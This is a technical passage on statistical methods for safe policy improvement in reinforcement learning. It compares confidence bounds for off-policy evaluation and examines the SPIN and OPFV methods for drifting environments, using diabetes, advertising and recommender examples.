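The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the data. The program draws n weighted returns at random from the records, putting each one back before the next draw, and computes their average. It repeats this 2,000 times and sorts the results. In the simplest version, the 95% lower bound is the value that 5% of the averages fall below. Thomas and colleagues prefer a version called BCa, for "bias corrected and accelerated", which adjusts that 5% point for bias and skew. (A further variant, the wild bootstrap, is useful when performance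 drifts over time.)

The bootstrap assumes that the records resemble the distribution they came from. Its error rate approaches δ as the data grow, but it has no guarantee for a finite sample. Like the t-test, it handles rare disasters poorly, because resampling cannot produce an event that is absent from the records.

The table compares the methods on the ten-decision example, with δ = 5% and every return equal to 1. All the methods assume that episodes are independent.

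| Method | Other main assumption | Coverage | Episodes for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | known largest value | exact | 1,800,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | known largest value | exact | 31,000 |
| Cut-off bound | no negative returns | exact | 33,000 |
| Student's t | average is nearly normal | approximate | 5,600 |
| BCa bootstrap | records resemble the source | approximate | similar to Student's t |

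The cut-off has no advantage here because a largest weight of 110 is no longer a problem with that many episodes. A patient who supplies one episode a day would take 15 years to supply even 5,600. With a single random decision per episode, as when the calculator draws once a day, the t-test would need only about 100 episodes and Hoeffding's inequality about 380.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, their other 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues measured how often three of these bounds fail. They drew samples from a distribution with a long right tail, like that of weighted returns, and computed 95% lower bounds for sample sizes from 20 to 2,000, with 100,000 trials. The cut-off bound never failed. The t-test's failure rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in larger ones. BCa's was close to 5% at all sample sizes.

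The t-test is conservative here because small samples usually miss the rare large values, which makes the average too low. The same skew makes an upper bound on a weighted harm score fail more often than δ allows, because the sample usually misses the rare, heavily weighted harmful episodes and so tends to underestimate both the average and the standard deviation. This is another reason to count harm avoided.

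An exact bound is not always worth the extra data it requires. Thomas and colleagues point out that all these methods assume the environment stays the same, and that if it doesn't, the resulting error may matter more than any error from the t-test's assumption of normality. They mention that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day because of such changes. The bounds are also valid for only one test on a given set of records, so a clinic that checks again each week needs a different kind of bound.

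### Data needs and error rates in the 2015 experiments

Thomas and colleagues also tried the cut-off bound on an advertising problem. They used data on visitors to a Fortune 50 company's website to build a simulator in which a program chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor. The existing policy produced 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the candidate 0.086, an improvement of 12%.

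With 2 million simulated visitors, the 95% lower bound for the candidate reached 0.077, just above the existing policy's performance, and with 5 million it reached 0.0803. Running the candidate itself for another million visitors then raised the bound to about 0.081. Hoeffding's bound never got above −22. The real website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so 2 million was about a week's traffic, but a school or clinic could never collect that much data.

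The second paper built the bounds into a complete learning algorithm, which needed far fewer episodes. On mountain car, Thomas and colleagues obtained a safe improvement from 900 episodes with the cut-off bound. Adding cross-validation, which kept the search for a candidate policy from fitting chance patterns, reduced this to 400. With BCa, as few as 50 were enough. Mountain car probably took fewer episodes than the advertising problem partly because its first policy left much more room for improvement, while clicks on ads were rare and the gain there was small.

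The algorithm was allowed to accept an unsafe policy 5% of the time. It never did so in a simple maze or in an advertising problem based on another company's data, and on mountain car its error rate was below 0.6% with every type of bound. These are good results, but the advertising curves average only ten trials, and an algorithm that failed 5% of the time would have no failures in ten trials 60% of the time. The experiments also used an estimate of the first policy's performance as the minimum for new policies, without allowing for the error in that estimate. To compare two policies properly, a test has to bound the difference in their performance.

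### Accepting some bias to reduce the variance

Ordinary importance sampling has no bias but a great deal of variance. Most alternatives accept some bias in exchange for a more stable estimate. The smallest change is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes:

estimate = Σ (w × return) ÷ Σ w

The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest recorded returns, so a single weight of 110 cannot move it to an impossible value. With only one episode, however, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the recorded return, which reflects the logging policy. As data accumulate, the estimate moves towards the candidate's true performance.

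Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, argue that this bias is harmless when the only question is whether the candidate beats the logging policy. A bias towards the logging policy's performance should not make a worse candidate look better than that policy. The argument is good when the logging policy is also the baseline. It fails if the records come from old settings that were better than the baseline, because the bias could then make a candidate that is worse than the baseline look better than it.

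A model-based estimator uses the records to learn how the environment responds to each action, then simulates the candidate in that model. It doesn't need weights or logging probabilities, and it can evaluate a candidate that never varies its actions. But if the model cannot represent the real environment, more data will not remove the error, and a bootstrap interval will shrink around the wrong value.

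Hanna and colleagues simulated a vehicle steering around cliffs. When they used the wrong kind of equation for the vehicle's motion, the lower bound settled at a value that was too low. That is inefficient but safe, whereas a bound that was too high would have let bad policies pass. They also derived a limit on the model's bias, but it was too loose to subtract from the bound in practice.

Doubly robust estimators combine a model with importance weights. For one decision, the estimate for each record is

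Σ π_c(a|s) × q(s,a) + w × (r − q(s,a))

The first term sums over all possible actions, and q(s,a) is the reward that the model predicts for action a in situation s. The second term corrects the prediction for the action actually taken, using the observed reward, r. If the weights are right, the correction removes the model's error on average, and if the model is right, r − q averages zero, so errors in the weights don't bias the estimate. The weights now multiply only the model's errors, so if those errors are a tenth as large as the rewards, the variance due to the weights falls to roughly a hundredth. Jiang and Li extended this method from single decisions to sequences of decisions. Thomas and Brunskill, in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, then combined it with weighted importance sampling, producing an estimator that often had a mean squared error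 orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods.

The corrected values can be negative, so the cut-off bound doesn't apply to them directly, and researchers usually combine doubly robust estimates with approximate intervals. Hanna and colleagues bootstrapped a weighted doubly robust estimate and, separately, a purely model-based one. In both test problems, these gave tighter bounds than importance sampling with the same data. Their error rates were near or below the permitted 5%, except with extremely little data, such as two episodes. Hanna and colleagues recommend the weighted doubly robust estimate when the model's quality is unknown, and exact bounds when safety is essential and there is enough data.

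Marginalized importance sampling avoids multiplying factors by using, at each step, the ratio of how often the two policies reach a given situation and take a given action. If earlier doses had no lasting effect in the two-dose example, this ratio would be 1.6 or 0.4 at every step, however long the episode. With the reward split into ten equal parts, the variance would fall from 3.4 to about 0.04. But the ratios depend on how often each situation occurs, so they usually have to be estimated even when the logging probabilities are known. The method also requires the recorded situation to contain everything relevant about the past.

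### Recent work on intervals

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to get narrower intervals from limited data, and most of the new guarantees are approximate. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds synthetic episodes from a generative model. It averages the returns that the model predicts for the candidate policy, then corrects this average using the mean gap between the weighted real returns and the model's predictions for the same starting points. With this correction, a poor model mainly widens the interval rather than shifting it. In simulations of inventory control, robots and medical treatment, and on hospital records, the intervals reached the intended coverage and were at least as narrow as those from real data alone.

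Mandyam and colleagues sometimes cap the weights at the square root of the number of episodes, and their proofs do not account for the bias this causes. With 1,000 episodes, the cap is about 32. In the two-dose example, the cap would affect only episodes with the maximum weight of 110, but it would still lower the estimate of an average return of 1 to 0.92. When returns are never negative, the bias can only lower the estimate, which is the safe direction for a lower bound.

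In *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) generate bootstrap samples from a fitted model instead of resampling whole recorded episodes. This lets them use incomplete records, such as those of a patient who changed clinics during treatment. In one test with 100 episodes, their 95% intervals were 11% narrower than those from resampling whole episodes, with similar coverage.

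A second test, in which a wrong step off a cliff cost 50 points, shows the risk. This is how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value, in 100 repetitions:

| Episodes | Resampling whole episodes | Sampling from a fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 86% |
| 200 | 94% | 88% |
| 500 | 93% | 95% |

With 50 episodes, the model-based intervals missed the true value 28% of the time, more than five times the intended rate. Some of those misses would be harmless in a safety test, because only an interval that is too high can let a bad policy pass. Still, a patient generates only about 50 to 200 episodes between appointments, and a user who asked for 95% confidence would have no warning that the actual confidence level was lower. The intervals from whole episodes kept their coverage by being very wide, averaging 944 points with 50 episodes.

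A different kind of coverage, how well the records represent the situations the candidate policy would reach, explains much of this. In *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, Amortila and Krishnamurthy (2026) study methods that predict returns as a weighted sum of features and derive finite-sample error bounds that depend on a measure of this coverage.

Other researchers have estimated ranges for individual outcomes rather than for the average. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives a range for the reward from a single decision under a new policy, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) does something similar for long series of decisions. Such a range would give a patient a better idea of what to expect than an interval for the average would. It does not replace the safety test, because the outcomes of two policies can overlap widely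 even when one policy is clearly better on average.

*Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best performance that any policy could achieve, with a confidence interval, even if the logging policy changed over time. The method assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and the interval's coverage is approximate. The interval could help a doctor decide whether to collect more data after an algorithm returns No Solution Found. If the top of the interval is barely above the baseline's performance, the doctor has little reason to collect more data in the hope of a better policy.

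## Forecasting performance when conditions drift

Importance sampling estimates how well a candidate policy would have performed during the period the records cover. A doctor choosing new insulin settings needs to know how well those settings will work next week. In a stationary environment, expected performance is the same in both periods, but if the patient is changing, even a perfect estimate of past performance can be a poor prediction of next week's.

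Chandak and colleagues therefore write the guarantee in terms of a future episode. Their algorithm, SPIN (safe policy improvement for non-stationary settings), aims for

Pr(ρ(a(D), k + h) ≥ ρ(baseline, k + h)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ(policy, i) is a policy's performance in episode i, k is the last finished episode and h is the number of episodes ahead. As before, a(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns for the data set D. The inequality compares the new policy with the baseline in the same future episode, so the standard falls if the baseline prescription suits the patient less and less. A new policy can then meet the requirement and still do worse next month than the baseline does today.

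### If the future can be anything

Suppose a patient's records are compatible with two futures. In one, the candidate beats the baseline tomorrow. In the other, the patient's body changes overnight and the candidate does worse. An algorithm has the same records in both cases, so it deploys the candidate with the same probability. If δ is 5%, that probability can be at most 5%, because the bad future might be the real one. The algorithm will then also keep the baseline at least 95% of the time when the candidate would have been better. More records do not help, because a longer history is just as compatible with a sudden change tomorrow.

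No algorithm can both satisfy the inequality here and reliably find improvements. A useful method therefore has to assume that some futures will not happen, and the strength of its guarantee depends on how well that assumption is justified.

### Small changes in the rules, large changes in performance

Researchers usually assume that the rules of the environment change only slightly from one episode to the next, and they use two numbers to limit the change. ε_R is the most that the expected reward for any action in any situation can change, and ε_P is the most that the probabilities of the next situation can change, added up over all possible next situations. For example, an ε_P of 0.01 allows half a percentage point of probability to move from one outcome to another.

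Under this assumption, Chandak and colleagues prove that the performance of any fixed policy changes by at most L per episode, and so by at most L × h over h episodes, where

L = γR_max ε_P ÷ (1 − γ)² + ε_R ÷ (1 − γ)

R_max is the largest possible size of a single reward. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives t decisions into an episode by γᵗ. These weights add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.95, so a change of ε_R in every reward can change performance by up to 20 times as much. A change in the probabilities can do more damage because it alters which situations the patient reaches, and each of those affects all the later ones, so 1 − γ is squared in the ε_P term.

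With R_max at 1 and both ε at 0.01, the bound soon becomes useless unless γ is small:

| γ | L | Range of possible returns | Episodes until the bound spans the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | −2 to 2 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | −10 to 10 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 4.0 | −20 to 20 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −100 to 100 | 2 |

Comparing two policies is even harder, because the candidate could get worse while the baseline gets better. With γ at 0.95, a candidate would need to lead by 8 points today to be sure of staying ahead tomorrow, even if we knew today's performance exactly.

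A tighter proof would not help much, because slight changes in how a body responds can add up to a large change in how well a treatment works. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the change in performance equals the bound, but they set γ to 0, which removes the ε_P term. A different example shows that this term is realistic too. Suppose a patient starts a long episode in good control, which earns a reward of 1 per decision, and may slip into poor control, which earns −1 per decision from then on. If the chance of slipping rises from zero to 0.5% per decision, ε_P is 0.01 and performance falls from 20 to 16.5, a drop of 3.5 where the ε_P term allows 3.8. After ten such increases, performance is 0.5.

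### Assuming a smooth trend

SPIN puts the assumption on performance itself. For each policy, performance over time has to follow a curve of a known type, plus noise:

performance in episode i = φ(i) · w + noise

The designer chooses φ(i), a short list of functions of the episode number, and regression estimates the weights, w. If the list contains only the constant 1, the curve is a horizontal line, which is the stationary assumption. Adding i allows a sloping line, and adding sines and cosines allows waves. Each policy can have its own weights. The noise must average zero and be independent across episodes, but its size can vary between episodes and its distribution can be unknown.

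A large practical advantage of this approach is that the designer only has to model one number per policy over time. To model a changing patient, the designer would have to describe how every situation and every dose response evolves.

The assumption is also harder to interpret than a limit on ε_P and ε_R. One conference reviewer of the paper by Chandak and colleagues could not see what the assumption implied about changes in the environment's rules, and Chandak's blog post lists this as an open question. Another reviewer asked how many real problems would satisfy it. The paper suggests that users run goodness-of-fit tests, which check how well a curve describes the data. These tests can expose a bad choice of curve, but a good fit to the last six months does not show that the curve will hold next month.

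The list of functions also stays fixed as the records grow, so the whole history has to follow one overall pattern, such as a repeating cycle. Chandak and colleagues suggest relaxing this requirement with autoregressive models, which predict each value from the few before it. They do not claim that SPIN is safe when performance jumps, as it might after a sensor is changed.

### From old records to a forecast

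Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues introduced the idea of treating off-policy evaluation as a forecasting problem in their work on digital marketing, *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) then used such forecasts to search for policies in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*. In three simulated problems, their algorithm, Prognosticator, coped better with change than two methods that keep adjusting a policy to recent data. However, it has no safety test. SPIN adds a confidence interval to the same forecast.

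The method first uses per-decision importance sampling to get one estimate from each past episode of how the candidate would have performed that day. It then fits the curve to these estimates by least squares and evaluates the curve h episodes ahead.

Suppose a candidate's estimates for the last five days are 10.2, 8.8, 8.1, 6.9 and 6.0, and the baseline has been steady at 7. The candidate's mean is 8.0, which favours switching to it. But a straight line fitted to the five estimates falls by 1.03 a day and gives a forecast of 4.9 for day 6, which is below the baseline.

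| Day | Estimate | Fitted line | Error | Weight in the day 6 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.06 | +0.14 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 8.8 | 9.03 | −0.23 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 8.00 | +0.10 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 6.97 | −0.07 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 5.94 | +0.06 | 0.8 |

As the last column shows, the forecast is a weighted sum of the five estimates. The latest day has the largest weight and the two oldest have negative weights, so a better result on day 1 would make the decline steeper and the forecast lower. A search for the policy with the best forecast can therefore favour policies that would have done badly long ago, and the Prognosticator paper reports that this can help.

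A simpler way to handle drift is to average only the most recent data. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, using film ratings from about 2,000 active users of the website MovieLens, divided into 60-day periods. Adding one earlier period to the current one biased the estimates so much that the 95% intervals no longer had 95% coverage. The researchers got valid and narrower intervals by using old data only to predict rewards, then correcting the predictions with importance-weighted data from the current period.

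Liu and colleagues also fed several kinds of estimate into a forecasting regression like SPIN's. Some estimates from pooled data were accurate for the current period but gave poor forecasts of the next. They hypothesize that a regression can average out noise in roughly unbiased estimates but cannot remove bias. If they are right, it is reasonable to fit a curve to SPIN's noisy day-by-day estimates.

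### Intervals from flipped errors

A safety test needs a margin of error around the forecast of 4.9, and three things make that margin hard to calculate. The patient has lived through only one sequence of days, so there is no second history to compare it with. Importance weights occasionally produce enormous values. The noise also varies from day to day, partly because different policies may have chosen the doses on different days.

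These features rule out the usual methods. Student's t-test assumes that errors are normal and have equal variance. The ordinary bootstrap resamples whole days, which treats the date as random when it is fixed. Resampling the errors would move a large error from a noisy day to a quiet one. Resampling blocks of consecutive days requires a stationary process.

Chandak and colleagues use the wild bootstrap, a technique from econometrics. For each day, the program tosses a coin, flips the sign of that day's error if the coin shows tails, and adds the error back to the fitted line's value for that day. This produces an alternative history with the same trend and the same amount of noise on each day. The program then fits a new line to that history and makes a new forecast.

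Suppose the coin in the example shows tails on days 2, 3 and 5. The alternative history is then 10.20, 9.26, 7.90, 6.90 and 5.88, which gives a forecast of 4.73 for day 6. Five errors have 2⁵, or 32, possible combinations of signs, which give forecasts from 4.73 to 5.09. Thirty days would have more than a billion combinations, so the program draws a sample. Chandak and colleagues drew 500 for each safety test.

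To compute the interval, the program divides the change in the forecast under each alternative history by that history's own standard error, which gives a ratio like the one in a t-test. It then multiplies extreme percentiles of these ratios by the standard error of the real forecast, which is the square root of the sum of (weight × error)², or 0.087 here. The most extreme of the 32 ratios is about 3.4, so the margin is 0.30 and the interval runs from 4.6 to 5.2. Real importance-weighted estimates would scatter much more and give a far wider interval.

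The method rests on a theorem that the interval's coverage approaches the chosen level as the number of past episodes grows without limit. The theorem requires the smooth trend, independent episodes, a curve built from sines and cosines, and a logging policy that gives every action at least some minimum probability. It gives no guarantee for a finite number of episodes, so it can't be used to answer another reviewer's question about how much data SPIN needs before it is safe.

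Choosing the sign of each error by coin toss also makes the distribution of ratios symmetric. This preserves the size of each error but removes any tendency for large errors to be mostly positive, a tendency typical of importance-weighted returns. Losing this asymmetry is one reason to expect the real coverage to differ from the nominal level when data are scarce.

### Deciding whether to update

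SPIN splits its records into a search part and a test part, like other Seldonian algorithms. In the search part, it looks for the policy with the highest lower bound on future performance, with a small bonus for policies that keep some randomness, because later importance sampling depends on it. In the test part, it computes a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the baseline, and it deploys the candidate only if

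lower bound for the candidate > upper bound for the baseline

Each bound may fail with probability δ/2. If both hold, the candidate's future performance is above its lower bound and the baseline's is below its upper bound, so the candidate is better. The chance that at least one fails is at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ.

The candidate in the example has a lower bound of 4.6. The baseline has an upper bound of 7, because its past estimates do not vary, so SPIN keeps the baseline. If the same five estimates had come in the opposite order, the mean would still be 8.0, but the forecast would be 11.1 with a lower bound of 10.4, and SPIN would switch. A t-test on the average gives a lower bound of 6.4 for both orders, because the average does not depend on order.

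Bounding each policy separately is valid but somewhat wasteful. A day of illness may lower the estimates for both policies, and forecasting the difference between them would cancel some of this shared noise.

When h is more than 1, SPIN forecasts the average performance over the next h episodes. After those episodes, it adds the new records to the old ones, searches for a policy again and runs another test. In the published pseudocode, every test compares the new policy with the original baseline, and SPIN returns to that baseline whenever a test fails, even if an earlier learned policy passed.

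### A simulated recommender and a simulated patient

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN in two simulations. In the first, a recommender chooses products for a user whose interest in each product rises and falls in a cycle. The baseline picks each product with a probability proportional to the user's initial interest in it, as an expert might have set it up.

The second uses an open-source version of a type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Each episode is one day, divided into one-minute steps, and the policy is the familiar dose formula with two settings. The researchers made properties such as insulin sensitivity swing between two sets of values, and chose baseline settings that were nearly optimal for the first day. Performance in this simulation does not exactly follow any curve that SPIN could fit, so it also tests SPIN when the main assumption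 is only roughly true.

In both simulations, δ was 5% and the environment changed at one of four speeds, including zero. The comparison algorithm ran the same kind of safety test on average past performance, which is appropriate if the environment is stationary. The researchers tried 1,000 combinations of settings for each algorithm at each speed, with ten trials per combination for the recommender and one for the diabetes simulation, which was slower to run. They averaged the results over all combinations instead of reporting the best, because a clinic or company would not know the best one in advance.

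One reviewer asked how much each part of SPIN contributes. The published paper addresses this with six versions of the recommender experiment. These are the violation rates, meaning how often an algorithm ran a policy worse than the baseline:

| Version | Search/test split | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 50/50 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| SPIN | 75/25 | 0.0% | 3.6% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
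| SPIN | 25/75 | 0.0% | 4.6% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| SPIN, search for the highest forecast | 50/50 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 100/0 | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 50/50 | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |

The safety test accounts for most of SPIN's safety. An algorithm that forecasts the future in the same way but lacks the test ran a worse policy almost 40% of the time when conditions changed. Searching for the policy with the highest forecast, rather than the highest lower bound, hardly changed the violation rate, as one would expect if the protection comes from the held-out data.

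Chandak and colleagues describe SPIN's rates as near the 5% target, which is fair compared with the alternatives. But several of SPIN's rates are above 5%, and with up to 10,000 trials behind each one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The pseudocode also halves δ twice, which leaves 1.25% for each bound and 2.5% for the whole test. If the experiments followed it, the intervals did slightly worse against their target than the comparison with 5% suggests. The rates are also averages over all the technical settings, so some settings probably did worse.

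In the diabetes simulation, SPIN again stayed near 5% while the stationary test went well above it. The measurement is rougher here because nobody can calculate a policy's exact performance in this simulator. For each episode, the researchers compared the average return in runs that used a new policy with the average under the baseline. If the new policies did worse on average, all of those runs counted as violations, and otherwise none did. A few very good policies could therefore raise the average enough that several slightly harmful ones weren't counted.

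### Why slow drift fooled the stationary test

The stationary test had its highest violation rate, 19.8%, at the slowest non-zero speed of change, compared with 11.9% at the fastest. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change makes past results vary more, which widens the test's intervals, so fewer candidates pass and the baseline stays in use more often. When change is slow, the intervals stay narrow even though the average they estimate is out of date.

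Suppose a candidate averages 1 point more than a steady baseline over 50 days, but its performance declines in a straight line, with no other noise. If it declines by less than about 0.04 points a day, it will still be ahead on day 51, and switching to it is right. If it declines by more than about 0.29 points a day, its results are so spread out that a 95% lower bound on its average falls below the baseline, and the test rejects it. Between those rates, the test approves a candidate that has already become worse than the baseline.

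More data does not fix this. With 200 days of data and the same average lead, declines of about 0.01 to 0.15 points a day can make the test give the wrong result. The fastest of these declines is 15 times the slowest, compared with seven times for 50 days.

The calculation also suggests that Chandak's warning about slow change does not extend to extremely slow drift, which would be harmless over a short period. The stationary test had no violations at speed 0, so the risk must rise with speed before it falls, and the three speeds in the experiment seem to lie on the falling side. The experiment does not show where a real patient's drift would lie on this scale. The violation rate also does not measure how much worse the deployed policies were, and a slowly declining policy may be only slightly worse than the baseline when the test approves it.

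Still, the result shows that a stationary test can accept the wrong candidate precisely because drift is hard to notice. This weakens a common excuse for relying on such a test, that conditions seem to change little from week to week.

### The price of forecasting

The same six versions of the recommender experiment show how much each algorithm gained over the baseline, on a normalised scale:

| Version | Search/test split | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
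|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 50/50 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| SPIN | 75/25 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| SPIN | 25/75 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SPIN, search for the highest forecast | 50/50 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Forecast without a safety test | 100/0 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 50/50 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

When conditions did not change, SPIN gained 0.62, about a quarter less than the stationary test's 0.85, because it guards against drift. Part of the shortfall comes from SPIN's forecast rather than its conservative test, since the version that forecasts without any test gained only 0.73.

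Estimating a trend takes more data than estimating an average. If every day is equally noisy, a straight-line forecast for the next day has about twice the standard error of an average of the same days, so it needs about four times as many days to reach the same margin of error. Curves with more terms usually need even more data.

Forecasting further ahead also increases the uncertainty. In the experiments, h was between 2 and 8, but a doctor may not see a patient again for three months. A straight-line forecast of average performance over the next 90 days, based on the last 180, has about 2.8 times the standard error of a simple average. A candidate would need a large advantage to pass, and the linear trend would have to continue for another three months.

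When conditions did change, SPIN gained more than twice as much as the stationary test in the recommender. It also gained about as much as the untested version, or more, so the safety test did little to reduce performance there. A 75/25 split left a small test set, so fewer good candidates passed and the gains were smaller. In the diabetes simulation, SPIN and the stationary test gained about the same. The stationary test sometimes found better policies than SPIN did, but it also deployed harmful ones that offset the benefit.

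A designer could reasonably choose either test. If an environment is very likely to be stationary, the stationary test finds more improvement and is equally safe. But slow drift and no drift look alike in a short record, and the patient bears the harm if the designer guesses wrong.

### What SPIN leaves uncovered

SPIN assumes that something outside the system, such as a growing body or a change of season, drives the change, not past actions. Tutoring doesn't fully fit this assumption, because students change partly as a result of the lessons. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, by Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, later addressed change that the system's own actions cause. The sines and cosines can represent regular seasons. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) instead builds features of time into the importance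 weights.

Adding information to the description of the situation can sometimes remove the need for forecasting. For example, a tutor that could measure a student's knowledge exactly would not need to forecast. But the designer has to know what to measure, and a policy that reacts to a new measurement needs records that include that measurement.

SPIN also tests each new candidate on old and new test records together, because using only fresh records would waste most of the data. The results of earlier tests influence which policy collects the next records, so the episodes are not fully independent, although the theorem requires them to be. Chandak and colleagues argue that the resulting error is negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming stationarity. Their experiments support that comparison, but they do not separate the effect of reusing test records from that of approximate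 intervals, and either could explain rates above 5%. Statistical corrections for repeated tests exist, but they require more data.

The method also has the weaknesses of importance sampling, and regression does not remove the noise in estimates from long episodes. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimating the logging probabilities afterwards may increase violations. All the evidence for SPIN comes from simulations in which the researchers chose how conditions would change, mostly in regular cycles that suit its curves. For this reason, they urge caution in quoting the results.

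### Forecasting the environment instead

Other researchers forecast the environment itself, as in *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which predicts the rules of the next period and looks for a nearly optimal policy under them. This can make better use of data when the change has a simple cause. But it assumes the system can observe, with some noise, a quantity that accounts for all of the change, and few clinics could identify that quantity for a given patient.

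Research on safety under changing conditions is still sparse, according to *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026). *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) addresses the problem in simulated driving. The program infers hidden conditions, such as how aggressive other drivers are, from the start of each episode and predicts how they will develop over at least ten more episodes. It uses the predictions to set safe distances and blocks manoeuvres that would violate them. Collisions fell substantially, including at rates of change not used in training. The method limits individual actions and does not test whether a new policy beats an old one. It also depends on hidden conditions following a predictable pattern, much as SPIN depends on a smooth trend.

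A similar approach to diabetes forecasts blood sugar over the next few hours. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight algorithms to respect safety limits on one group of simulated patients and found that the resulting policies often broke the limits on new patients. Conditions here differ between patients rather than over time, but the policies failed for the same reason as the stationary test, because the limits held only under the conditions in the training data. They added a filter that predicts each patient's blood sugar after several possible doses and steers the policy away from the risky ones. For two of the stronger algorithms, time in the healthy range rose by 13 to 14%. The filter makes the policy less likely to choose a dose it predicts is dangerous, but does not always prevent that choice, and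 it does not limit, as δ does, the chance that the policy as a whole is worse than the doctor's.

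## Sudden, seasonal and self-caused change

SPIN's forecasts require each policy's performance to follow a smooth curve that past actions do not affect. Many changes break that requirement. Viewers choose different videos at the weekend, a painkiller loses its effect because the patient keeps taking it, a tutoring program moves to a school with different students, and an infection raises a patient's insulin needs overnight. Old records can still help in each case, but the designer must replace smoothness with another assumption, and the high-confidence guarantee holds under only some of the alternatives.

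### Patterns that come back

If Saturdays resemble one another, past Saturdays are a good guide to next Saturday, even if Friday was very different. Shimizu and colleagues, in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use this idea in an estimator called OPFV. The designer chooses a time feature, such as the day of the week or the season, and OPFV gives extra weight to past records that match the target date on that feature. It handles single decisions, such as which video to recommend, rather than series of decisions.

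OPFV extends the doubly robust estimate, which corrects a model's predictions with importance-weighted data. Each record contributes

Σ π_c(a|s) × q(s,a,t′) + m × w × (r − q(s,a,t))

and the estimate is the average contribution. The sum runs over all possible actions, t is the date of the record, t′ is the target date, q is the reward that the model predicts, r is the observed reward and w is the usual importance weight. The new factor is m. It is zero if the record does not share the target's time feature, and otherwise it is 1 divided by the share of records that do. With a Saturday target and equal numbers of records for each weekday, m is 7 for Saturdays and 0 for all other days.

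The records must include some dates with the target's feature, so a summer of data can't support an estimate for December. Even then, no two Saturdays are exactly alike. The bias of OPFV is the average, over the matching records, of

[R(s,a,t) − R(s,a,t′)] − [q(s,a,t) − q(s,a,t′)]

where R is the true expected reward and the candidate policy chooses the actions. The model can therefore be wrong about how much people enjoy a video, as long as it is wrong by the same amount on both dates. What it has to get right is the change between them.

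Suppose a video's average reward on the last four Saturdays was 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and it will be 0.80 next Saturday. If the model doesn't account for time, OPFV returns the average, 0.925, which is 0.125 too high. If the model has learned the decline but repeats the latest value for future dates, OPFV returns 0.85, which is 0.05 too high. The second error is realistic because Shimizu and colleagues use a random forest in their simulations. This type of model averages past outcomes, so it can't continue a decline below the lowest value in its data.

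A finer time feature, such as the hour of each weekday, makes the matching dates more alike but leaves fewer of them. To choose a feature from the data, Shimizu and colleagues estimate each candidate's squared bias, using the finest feature as the reference, add the variance and pick the candidate with the smallest total. In a simulated year with eight seasons, estimates based on the chosen feature were almost as accurate as those based on the true seasons. When the seasons had little influence on rewards, OPFV did about as well as methods that ignore time.

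The real-world test used KuaiRec, a data set from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The researchers trained policies on records from 5 July to 4 August 2020 and estimated their value over the following month. The reward was the time a person spent playing a video divided by its length. These are the means and standard deviations over ten runs:

| Method | Policy value |
|---|---|
| OPFV, time feature picked from the data | 1.67 ± 0.63 |
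| OPFV, day of the week | 1.60 ± 0.56 |
| Reward model that assumes stationarity | 1.48 ± 0.31 |
| Trend forecasting (Prognosticator) | 1.39 ± 0.59 |
| Doubly robust, assumes stationarity | 1.15 ± 0.57 |
| Importance sampling, assumes stationarity | 1.02 ± 0.70 |

OPFV performed best, but ten runs with this much variation are weak evidence that it is better. The gap of 0.28 between OPFV and trend forecasting is about one standard error, so two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about three times in ten if the runs are independent. Trend forecasting also did slightly worse than a reward model that ignores time. No viewers were shown the recommendations, and the values are off-policy estimates averaged over three estimators.

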